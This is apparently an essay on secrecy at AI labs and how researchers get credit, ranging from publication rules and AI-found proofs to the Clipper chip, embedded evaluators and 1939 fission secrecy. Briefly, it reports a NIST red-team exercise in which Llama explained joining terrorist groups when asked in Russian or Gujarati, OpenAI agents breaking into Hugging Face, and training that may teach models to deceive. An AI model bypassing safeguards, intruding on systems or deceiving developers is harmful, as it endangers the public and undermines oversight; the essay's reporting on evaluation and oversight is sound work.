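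Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, considered resigning that September. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* attributes this partly to the appointment of another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, as chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence group. LeCun also disagreed with the company's reliance on large language models. In November he told colleagues he would leave at the end of the year to start a company, as Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported. Because he had these other reasons to leave, his departure is weak evidence about the effect of publication rules.

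Chinese companies have moved less toward secrecy. Grasso (2026), in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche*, reports that they publish more consistently than American ones and favor open models. Moonshot AI, for example, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model for anyone to download. China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), though those counts include papers from universities as well as companies.

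### How much do AI companies publish?

A team led by John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor known for questioning the reliability of medical research, tried to measure this in July 2026. It examined all 317 AI "unicorns" (private companies valued at more than $1 billion) that existed between 1998 and 2025. The team counted a paper only if a company researcher was its first author, who has usually done most of the work, or its last author, who has usually led the group.

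By that standard, 166 of the companies, or 52 percent, had never published anything, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. In 2025 the whole group led 950 of the world's roughly 919,000 AI papers, about one in a thousand. Those 950 were nearly half of the 2,077 qualifying papers the team found for the period since 1998, so the companies' output, though tiny, does not seem to have been shrinking.

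Counting individual authors gives a better picture of careers. Only eight researchers at OpenAI had led five or more papers, although the company employed about 4,500 people. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those employees sell products or keep the computers running, and the count leaves out anyone in the middle of an author list. Still, very few people at the company had the publication record a university would expect of a senior scientist. Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company with about half as many employees, also had eight researchers who had led at least five papers. It had published 53 papers with more than 200 citations each, compared with OpenAI's 30.

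The study cannot show the effects of DeepMind's or Meta's rules, because Google and Meta are publicly traded and so do not count as unicorns. It also left out blog posts and technical reports, which many AI companies prefer to journals. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, told 许 (2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*) that where a company published mattered less than whether it released enough code, data or model weights for others to check the work and build on it.

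Ioannidis's team also found almost no correlation (0.017) between how much a company was worth and how many papers it published. Investors apparently don't value a company more for publishing papers, so it has little financial reason to let its staff write them.

### The same paper can be worth different amounts

The Transformer paper shows how far the interests of a company and its researchers can diverge. Nur Ahmed, who studies AI at the University of Arkansas, said that a drug company can publish a finding and protect it with a patent, whereas an AI company often gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Google did patent parts of the Transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta pointed out that nobody pays Google for it.

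"Attention Is All You Need" was much more valuable to the eight researchers who signed it. One of them, Noam Shazeer, left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and later returned. His move to OpenAI in June 2026 made news, The Information reported. Rivals could learn what he had done without Google's permission, because they had been using his published work for years.

Publishing the first Llama paper may have helped other companies recruit Meta's researchers. More than half of the paper's authors left Meta within months, according to Fortune (2025). Their names were on a well-known paper while other companies were hiring, although this does not prove that the paper caused them to leave. An employer who saw the departures might conclude that author lists help competitors recruit.

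Not all researchers put publication first. Some, like Carlini, leave a good job so that they can publish. But at a machine learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, a line of young PhDs constantly surrounded OpenAI's booth, The Information reported, even though few people at OpenAI lead many papers. The line suggests that many researchers will accept publishing less in exchange for something else, perhaps the pay, the computing power or the chance to work on the strongest models.

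### What takes the place of papers?

A researcher who cannot publish needs other evidence of what she can do. The closest substitute for a paper is the technical report that a company often issues with a new model. These reports have become less informative. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, training data size or training duration for several of their largest systems. A report may therefore name an engineer without describing her work.

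Long author lists also make it hard to tell what each person did. Suppose Hanna's company launches a chatbot and lists her among 600 contributors in alphabetical order. An outsider can tell that she worked there and that somebody thought her work relevant, but not whether she invented the training method or checked the Danish translations. If the company grouped contributors by task and named those who led each one, a later employer could learn much more about her work without learning the method.

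Millions of people can see that the chatbot works, but they usually associate it with the company or its chief executive. Hanna can say in a job interview that she was on the team, but she may not be free to describe the problem she solved, so the interviewer has to judge her by how she talks about problems in general.

Former colleagues can fill some of this gap. AI companies recruit from one another, so an applicant has often worked with someone at the company she is applying to. That person can vouch for her ability without revealing secrets, though only in general terms. Sharing confidential details is risky. OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling confidential information, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), which relays a report by Axios.

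Pay is also a sign of reputation, because a company that makes a large offer must think the person is worth it. The same article reports that some researchers' compensation packages are worth hundreds of millions of dollars and that this small group can influence company strategy. Scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories rarely had such bargaining power, since few other employers could use their secret skills. However, a large offer mostly impresses other companies, because a university committee wants to know what the candidate discovered and can't learn that from a salary.

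### Who gains and who loses?

Secrecy does the least harm to researchers who became known before it tightened. LeCun and Shazeer could move because their work was already widely read. Carlini could choose between joining Anthropic, starting a nonprofit for which he had several potential funders, and applying for a university post. He called it a "huge privilege" to dictate the terms of his own employment. He admitted that Anthropic had given him some special treatment and that he did not know whether anyone else could get the same assurances about publishing.

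Secrecy may even benefit engineers whom rival companies already know privately. If papers no longer show who a company's best engineers are, a recruiter who has worked with them knows something other recruiters don't. He can hire a brilliant but unpublished engineer before a bidding war starts. She gets a good job, although probably for less pay than if several companies had known about her.

Junior researchers have more to lose, as they did in Hill and Stein's races. A new PhD who spends four years on secret training methods has only the papers she wrote as a student to show at her next interview. If she has always worked at one company, she may also know few people elsewhere who can recommend her.

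Moving to a university is harder still, because academic hiring depends on papers and on letters from people who have read them. Some researchers avoid the problem by also holding a post at a university or research institute, as did 38 percent of the 1,988 company authors in Ioannidis's study. This gives them colleagues, students and projects that their company does not control. But the figure covers only people who had already published, so it doesn't show how many unpublished company researchers could get such a post.

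Researchers outside a company can gain recognition when it withholds its work. DeepMind's papers had attracted so many citations that they overshadowed other work, and The Next Web suggested that other laboratories might now receive more attention. Credit would then shift without any change in who did the best research. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, thought the harm would outweigh this benefit, because scientists everywhere would have less of DeepMind's work to build on. She doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as readily under the new rules.

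### Contracts that forbid criticism

Publication rules apply while someone works for the company, but other restrictions can last longer. In October 2026, two researchers who had left Google DeepMind in Britain over Google's military work drew attention to a clause in its contracts about criticizing the company. Andreas Kirsch posted the wording from an agreement he signed in 2024, which he said "forbids any criticism forever". Sofia Liguori told the BBC that in principle she could not criticize Google for the rest of her life. Their former colleagues then checked their contracts, and some found the same clause, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*.

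Most of the argument over the clause was about warning the public of dangers from AI, but the clause could also affect a researcher's reputation. Someone whose managers blocked her best paper might want to explain the gap in her record, or to say publicly that the company had credited her idea to somebody else. Either statement could count as criticism. Even Carlini's mild article about his departure would have been a risk for anyone bound by such a clause.

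British law cancels any contract term that would stop a worker from reporting matters such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. A complaint about a blocked paper would probably not qualify unless the paper revealed something of that kind. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause at all and thought it was meant to intimidate people.

On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also removed the lifetime restriction from contracts for new employees. Existing contracts did not change, and staff told the Washington Post they wanted the clause removed from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. The promise gives them less security than removing the clause would, because a later manager could change the policy.

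### When an unreleased model makes the discovery

Papers serve as proof of ability because readers assume that the authors had the ideas. That assumption failed in October 2026, when computer scientists Josh Alman of Columbia University and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT published a major result in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* and explained that an AI model had found it.

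One of the problems it concerns, 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −7, 2, 4, 5, for example, −7, 2 and 5 do. The textbook method takes on the order of *n*² steps for a list of *n* numbers. The other problem, all-pairs shortest paths, is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, which takes on the order of *n*³ steps for *n* points. Decades of work had brought only slight improvements. Researchers came to assume that the exponents could not be lowered, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems must be hard.

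The new method lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, *n*² divided by *n*^1.9992 is about 1.01, so the method would save only around 1 percent of the time even if each step took as long as before. But the new steps take far longer, so the method is probably impractical for now. It matters because it proves the assumption false.

An Anthropic employee had been using an unreleased Claude model to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. The employee asked it to verify and improve some proposed encryption schemes that rely on a related problem being hard to solve. The model instead found a faster way to solve that problem. It produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) during the session, and no person intervened.

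Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement. It also offered them payment and gave them access to the public version of Claude. They worked out why the algorithm succeeded, simplified and strengthened it, and found further consequences. They replaced one part of Anthropic's argument with steps that other researchers had already published, and they extended the method to answer questions that arrive one at a time. An internal Anthropic model later checked the main results in the proof language Lean.

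| Contributor | Contribution | Credit in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased Claude model | Found the algorithm | Named in the abstract as the discoverer, but not listed as an author |
| The Anthropic employee | Set the task and ran the session | Mentioned without a name |
| The people who built the model | Made the discovery possible | The company's name only |
| Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Understood, simplified and extended the result, and wrote the paper | Authors |
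| Earlier researchers | Published the methods on which the algorithm depends | Citations |

The paper is unusually frank about who did what. A reader who sees only the author list will still credit the discovery to two people who say they did not make it. They are listed as authors for a good reason, because they take full responsibility for the paper, which a model cannot do, and they can answer questions at a conference and correct mistakes.

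Alman and Vassilevska Williams also came close to making the discovery themselves. The algorithm multiplies large tables of numbers but skips the work needed only for unwanted entries in the answer. They had already tried similar approaches with different formulas, without success. Without the model, they might have found the right formula a few years later and received all the credit.

The anonymous employee has a weaker claim to credit than the person who supervised the attack on HAWK. That supervisor at least advised on organizing the project, while the employee set a task and the model solved a different problem. The model's builders contributed more to the result, but there may be hundreds of them, and none chose this problem. Merton's system of credit works best when a discovery has a few discoverers. Here the credit goes to the company on behalf of everyone who worked on the model,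 so an individual engineer can't use the paper as evidence of her own skill.

Earlier researchers did well by comparison. The algorithm builds on a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, when he and his colleagues at IBM were still keeping their attack on ciphers secret. He got no public credit for the secret work at the time, but researchers were still citing his published method 44 years later. Many of the other papers that Alman and Vassilevska Williams cite, including work by Vassilevska Williams herself, linked one hard problem to another, mostly to show that the problems were equally difficult. Researchers can now use those links to extend the faster method from one problem to the next.

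### A named mathematician and an unnamed employee

Anthropic does not always keep its people anonymous. On November 20, 2026, its mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge wrote that he had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. He guided Claude to a similar setting for the real problem, and from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". TechRadar's *Claude may have solved a $1 million math problem* notes that he had not yet fully understood the mathematics in the proof.

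Others gave Alpöge credit more readily than he took it. The organizations behind Lean and its library of proofs confirmed the result the next day and, in a statement quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale*, called it "Alpöge's proof" and congratulated him. When he used another Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, he had thanked a friend for asking the question and the model for answering it. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* introduced him as the person who had announced the result and credited the model with the counterexample.

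Alpöge contributed much more to the Riemann proof than the unnamed employee did to the 3SUM algorithm, so it is reasonable that he received more recognition. But he also had advantages unrelated to his contribution. He was already a Harvard mathematician, he announced the results himself, and he was free to describe how he had worked with the model. A colleague who guided a model just as skillfully to a weakness in widely used encryption could not announce the result or describe how they found it.

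Some discoveries involve almost no human work to credit. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, all by a single internal model, and later withdrew three of them. *New Math from OpenAI*, by thezvi, reports that the company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and that each solution took an average of three hours of computing. One result was a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," wrote the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, but writing the prompt would not earn anyone that medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

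Access to unreleased models may soon determine who can make a discovery at all. An employee with access may be able to solve problems that a better mathematician outside the company cannot solve with public tools. The company also controls which employees get to try, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it told its researchers to stop asking models about cryptography. Academics can still explain the results that Anthropic or OpenAI sends them, but the company chooses whom to ask.

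Some researchers dislike the role of verifying what AI models discover. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long computers must take to solve certain problems. Russell Impagliazzo, one of the researchers most closely associated with the hypothesis, said he would have preferred a person to find the proof and explain the thinking behind it, according to The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science’s biggest assumptions*. He worried that verification would become the main work left for people.

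If that happens, a paper will be weaker evidence of its authors' originality and stronger evidence of how well they can understand and explain a result. Alman and Vassilevska Williams demonstrated those skills in public. An employee who checks a model's secret discoveries may be just as skilled, but will have only her colleagues' word as proof.

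## What do secret projects gain, and what do they lose without open review?

Secrecy can affect the quality of research as well as researchers' careers. A team that works unobserved may try an idea its managers would have refused, but may also make a mistake an outsider would have noticed.

### Why a hidden team may take bigger risks

Studies of innovation usually find that organizations have better ideas when their staff share them freely. The CIA and similar agencies discourage sharing even between colleagues, yet they have produced some radical inventions. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) offer an explanation based on who takes the blame when research goes wrong.

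Their model has two people, a researcher with an unusual idea and a manager who must approve it before the agency can use it. Neither knows whether the idea will work. A pilot test would give them evidence but also cause political damage, such as an accusation of wasting public money. Using the finished product would cause further damage. Whoever makes a decision suffers the full damage from it, while the other person suffers less, for working at the same agency.

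In an open agency, the researcher needs the manager's permission to run the test, but in a secret one she can run it without telling him and go to him only if the results are good. She then bears the full cost of the test, and he bears that of using the product.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the test has a one-in-five chance of showing that the idea is worth using. If it does, each of them gains 10 from using the idea, and the person who approves it loses 6. The test causes a loss of 1, and a bystander bears a quarter of any loss.

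| Person | Expected gain from using the idea | Cost of the test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who approves the test | 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Researcher who tests in secret | 0.2 × (10 − 1.5) = 1.7 | 1 | +0.7 |
| Manager who does not know about the test | 0.2 × (10 − 6) = 0.8 | 0.25 | +0.55 |

In the model, a manager would refuse permission for a test that a researcher would run in secret, even though they have the same goals and face the same costs. The manager also does better not knowing about the test, because if he knew, he would have to stop it or take responsibility for it. He may therefore choose not to check on her even when checking is free and would reveal everything.

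Secrecy therefore helps most with ideas that will probably fail but would be very valuable if they worked, and with promising ideas that require scandalous research. Joseph and Poznansky expect secret teams to abandon more of their ideas after testing than open teams do, but also to produce more radical successes.

They illustrate the model with two American projects from the early Cold War. One was CORONA, the first US reconnaissance satellite, which began as an Air Force project. Donald Quarles, the secretary of the Air Force, would not let the team build even a mock-up without his approval. He preferred proven technology, and nobody had yet put a satellite into orbit. Members of the team then proposed to announce that the project was over and restart it secretly under the CIA.

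This is useful evidence because an open organization had held back an idea that a secret one later developed. But the Soviet launch of the first satellite in October 1957 also changed American officials' minds, and Joseph and Poznansky treat the period after it as effectively a separate case. The history therefore can't show that secrecy saved the project.

The other project was MKULTRA, the CIA's search for a method of mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, put the chemist Sidney Gottlieb in charge and gave him $300,000 exempt from the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, including an Army employee named Frank Olson, who fell to his death from a hotel window. Dulles criticized Gottlieb's judgment in a letter but did not investigate the wider program, and the experiments continued. After nearly a decade Gottlieb concluded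 that the drugs and techniques were too unpredictable to be useful.

Dulles behaved much like the manager in the model. But Gottlieb never explained why he hid the details, and he later destroyed the files. Two cases can't show how often secrecy leads to a success like CORONA rather than a failure like MKULTRA. The model also has a moral gap, since harm to the people Gottlieb drugged matters in it only as a possible source of trouble for him and Dulles.

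Secrecy makes research bolder when it hides the work from managers, but most AI secrecy hides it from outsiders. A lab whose managers approve every experiment would not become bolder just by publishing less.

A secret test also makes the researcher harder to trust, because she can exaggerate results that only she has seen. Joseph and Poznansky propose that the manager choose an "unscrupulous patriot", someone who doesn't mind controversy but would hate to see the country adopt a product that fails. Open science relies less on choosing the right person, because other researchers can check the work.

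### What later inventors lost

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep about 11,200 patent applications secret, roughly one in 25 filed. The orders came under a forerunner of today's invention secrecy law and covered subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used these orders to measure the harm done by secrecy.

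Officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing them with ordinary patents would mislead. Gross compared them with 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He also used differences in how long inventions stayed secret. The government lifted most of the remaining orders together in November 1945, so inventions from 1940 had usually been secret for much longer than those from 1945.

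Long secrecy reduced later invention. Gross adjusted for technology and date and found that, among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited by a later patent than those filed in 1940, which stayed secret longer. Patents in the comparison group showed no such pattern. The difference appeared mainly in patents that other inventors filed three or four years afterward, and then it faded. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions because of secrecy, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

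He found no such effect for firms with government research contracts. These firms could ask permission to show a secret invention to trusted suppliers, which may have let others build on it. If so, a lab could reduce the damage from withholding a result by sharing it with a few outside researchers.

Firms with a larger share of their applications under secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected technology, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small firms and those without government contracts. Some firms may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks they more likely cut back their research, because switching to trade secrets would have been easier for large firms.

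Secrecy also hurt sales, at least at the chemical company Du Pont. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in its 1944 and 1946 product catalogs, but by 1949 they were about as common as terms from other patents.

The orders seem to have kept the inventions secret. New technical words from the secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945.

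Gross's results for firms don't apply directly to a withheld AI paper, because a secrecy order also blocked the patent and the chance to profit from it. The loss of follow-on inventions is more relevant, since other researchers can't build on an AI method they have never seen.

### The flaw in the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it. The public could not examine Skipjack, so NIST invited five outside experts to review it.

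The experts met for three days in June and three in July, and did some work individually in between. Their *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) found no significant risk that anyone would break the cipher in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key. A Skipjack key was 24 bits longer than a DES key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack this way to cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

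The panel also found no significant risk of a faster attack, but this conclusion relied heavily on the NSA. A full evaluation would have taken many years of work, so the panel concentrated on reviewing how the agency had tested the cipher. The panel ran its own tests on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff. One member, David Maher of AT&T, was also working on the company's telephone device that used the chip.

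Matt Blaze, a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in 1994 without seeing the cipher. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), he recalls that the NSA gave him a card containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed to let him publish his findings.

Before two Clipper chips could communicate, the sender had to transmit a 128-bit block containing an encrypted copy of the conversation's key. Police could recover the key from this block. The receiving chip would not work without a valid block, but it could not decrypt the key inside. It could check only a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data, including the key.

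A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so about one random block in 65,536 would pass the check. A user could try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The two sides could then talk with Skipjack's full protection, and police who intercepted the block would find nothing useful in it.

The panel could easily have missed this because it had to judge whether an eavesdropper could break the cipher. NSA staff had told the panel about the block of data, but the panel postponed its verdict on the rest of the system, parts of which were unfinished. Blaze had a working device and could choose his own question, which was whether a user could evade the police. Open review brings in people like him, who ask questions that a panel's organizers did not think of or did not want answered.

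The panel had said that Skipjack must stay secret partly because anyone who knew the cipher could build a device that blocked police access. Blaze showed how to block that access using the government's own hardware, without knowing the cipher.

The government denied overlooking anything. In its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*, published in June 1994, NIST said its researchers had known that users could defeat the police access and had accepted this because doing so took so much effort. NIST quoted Blaze's own estimate of 28 minutes, which is far too long to wait for a telephone call to connect. It also noted that his method did not expose anyone's messages. These are fair points, but the public was debating whether to accept the chip and learned of this trade-off only because Blaze had found the weakness.

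The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within hours, *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) described an attack on a version with 16 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, and suggested that the cipher might not have a large margin of safety. The attack did not break the full cipher, so it did not contradict the panel. But outsiders had waited five years for this information because the design was secret.

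### Who can check a secret AI result?

AI labs and governments have several substitutes for open review. A government can use reviewers with security clearances, who may see results too dangerous to publish but can tell the public very little about them. When the British official Ollie Whitehouse called the secret encryption discovery of 2026 new and valid, outsiders had to trust him. Classified journals review papers more thoroughly, but only people with clearances can read those papers.

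Officials may also have no right to examine a lab's work. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. The Trump administration would not publish its own framework for AI security, so outsiders could not tell what an American review involved.

A lab can also invite outside experts, as Anthropic did before publishing its lattice papers. That review had an advantage over the Clipper panel's, because everyone else could soon read the papers and check the reviewers' judgment.

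Independent evaluators are organizations that test AI models for dangerous abilities or behavior. Many work under contract to the companies whose models they test. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) calls this work "second-party" and uses "third-party" only for researchers without a contract with the company. The industry uses "third-party" for both, which makes some evaluators sound more independent than they are.

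Even a fully independent test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is hard to know whether a model's test results apply outside the situations researchers tested.

### The dispute over evaluators' reports

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier labs promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI also promised evaluators editorial independence.

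Researchers set out their own terms on September 18 in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full control over their reports, the same access as senior employees, and protection from retaliation. They also asked each lab to admit several evaluation organizations and let them publish their disagreements. Under their proposal, labs could remove trade secrets and a few other kinds of sensitive information, but only within a time limit. More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

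In private negotiations, however, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over evaluators' publications on October 5, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' October article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The labs feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once.

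Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any major removals.

Since the open letter also accepted that labs could remove trade secrets, the two sides were closer than their public statements suggest. The harder problem is that the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, the way a company rewards a model during training may be commercially valuable and also be the reason the model learned to deceive people. If the company decides what to remove, it can leave an unwelcome conclusion unchanged but hide the evidence for it.

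A lab can influence a report even without the power to approve it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood investigated an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and received a more complete set of records only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admitted making some decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting evaluators.

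OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

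Apollo will test four specific claims, including that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to work against their developers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends this approach because evaluators can show a specific claim to be true or false. But like the Clipper review, this approach may miss a danger outside the chosen claims. Apollo's reports will at least list the questions it could not assess.

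Some critics distrust the evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the group behind the open letter is too close to the AI industry, through its donors and people who have worked on both sides. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, he added that the group's standard for independence overlooks pending job offers and cannot stop a company from using the prospect of future access to influence a current report. People who have worked at a lab may know best where to look for problems, but their experience does not address his concern about future access.

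This dependence also affects evaluators' reputations. If a report is mild, readers can't tell whether the model was safe, the company removed the worst evidence, or the evaluator softened the report to be invited back. An evaluator who finds something serious may get no credit if the company keeps the finding confidential.

A legal requirement for audits could make evaluators less dependent on invitations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an Illinois law that will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries. But the companies will still choose and pay the auditors, and a summary may leave out details other experts would need to check it.

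### A study that the government never published

A result can also stay secret for reasons unrelated to danger. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for example, would explain how to join terrorist groups if asked in Russian or Gujarati.

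NIST never published the finished report. Several people familiar with it told *Wired* that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that the report was held back because of the new administration's opposition to diversity programs. A former NIST employee said such studies had been very difficult to publish under President Biden too. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so the political explanation comes only from these mostly anonymous accounts.

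Publishing the report would have helped defenders as well as attackers. The companies with representatives at the exercise could start repairs, but developers of other models could not learn from the results. The participants had also found that some categories in NIST's own guidelines for AI risk were too vague to use, a useful criticism that would not have helped attackers.

NIST withheld the report without classifying it, so the ban on using classification to avoid embarrassment did not help the researchers. They lost a publication, and no official had to claim that their work was dangerous.

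### Overrated and overlooked

Secrecy can give weak work too much credit, as well as good work too little. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the applicants from a secret laboratory are excellent and worth 100 to an employer, and the other half are weak and worth 20. An employer who can't tell them apart might value each at the average, 60, which is 40 too low for the excellent researchers and 40 too high for the weak ones. If some of the excellent researchers then leave for open work, until only a quarter of those who remain are excellent, the average falls to 40. The excellent researchers who stay are now undervalued by 60, although their work is as good as before.

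References from trusted colleagues can partly make up for the lack of open review, but the most impressive claims may be the hardest to check. A company that says its model has found something too dangerous to publish advertises the model without having to show anyone how good the discovery was.

Governments can overrate secret work too. In the early 1950s American officials were convinced that the Soviet Union and China had mastered mind control, but they could not examine their rivals' research. This fear was one reason for MKULTRA. Gottlieb's failure to find a reliable method suggests that they had much less to fear than they believed.

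Many cryptographers mistakenly distrusted Skipjack because the NSA had designed it in secret, but the first public analysis did not break the full cipher. Blaze's discovery about the police access made the front page of *The New York Times*, and his managers at Bell Laboratories defended his right to publish it. In its report, the panel praised the care that had gone into Skipjack but did not name the cryptographer who developed it.

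## How can a result stay secret and its author still be credited?

The panel that reviewed Skipjack could have named its designer without revealing how the cipher worked. It is harder to credit someone whose whole result is secret, because she must be able to prove later what she knew and when. Nuclear physicists looked for a way to do this in 1939, when some of them wanted to stop publishing but few were willing to lose credit for being first.

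### Leo Szilard asks for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about nuclear weapons since the mid-1930s. He thought that if a particle could break up a nucleus and release more particles of the same kind, those might break up other nuclei in a chain reaction. He patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. The patent gave him a dated official record, but the historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that British physicists suspected him of wanting money.

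In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that scientists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus with neutrons, a process called fission. He feared that Nazi Germany would use it to build a bomb, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep their results from the public. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" when Szilard proposed this to him.

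Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, who was working on fission with Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski. Szilard said he might send a cable about secrecy in a few weeks. No cable came, and in March the French team found that fission does release neutrons. Delime (2022) describes how Kowarski took the paper to Le Bourget airport so that it would reach *Nature* quickly. The team believed that many others were doing the same experiment, but only one other group was, at Columbia.

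Szilard persuaded the Columbia group to delay its own papers. On March 31 his friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Halban with a plan to protect everyone's priority. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, but the editors would not print them until it was safe. The date a journal received a paper would show who was first. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

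Joliot-Curie replied a week later that he preferred to publish. He disliked secrecy in principle, and his team doubted that everyone would keep an agreement proposed by two refugees with little standing at Columbia. If others broke it, the French could lose recognition and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected German spies to obtain the manuscripts, and an American news release had wrongly suggested that their discovery was already public. According to Delime, Kowarski even suspected the plan's supporters of trying to take away the French lead.

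A date of receipt could have proved that the French were first, but it could not have brought them recognition or money while they stayed silent. Columbia gave up the plan and published too. On April 22 the French reported that each fission released three or four neutrons, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

### The papers that American journals held back

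Szilard kept trying after the war began. He suggested that the US government's uranium committee pay young physicists extra if they agreed not to publish, because they would give up more than established scientists would. The committee did very little. In February 1940 Szilard sent the *Physical Review* a paper on how to build a nuclear reactor and asked the editor not to print it yet. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student at Columbia, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

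Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, finally set up a working system for withholding papers on fission. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the American bomb project, dates his proposal for a censorship committee to April 1940. That summer, editors began sending fission papers to the committee before printing them. Its members read the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the others only to a few researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. The scheme was voluntary, and physicists ran it without the government.

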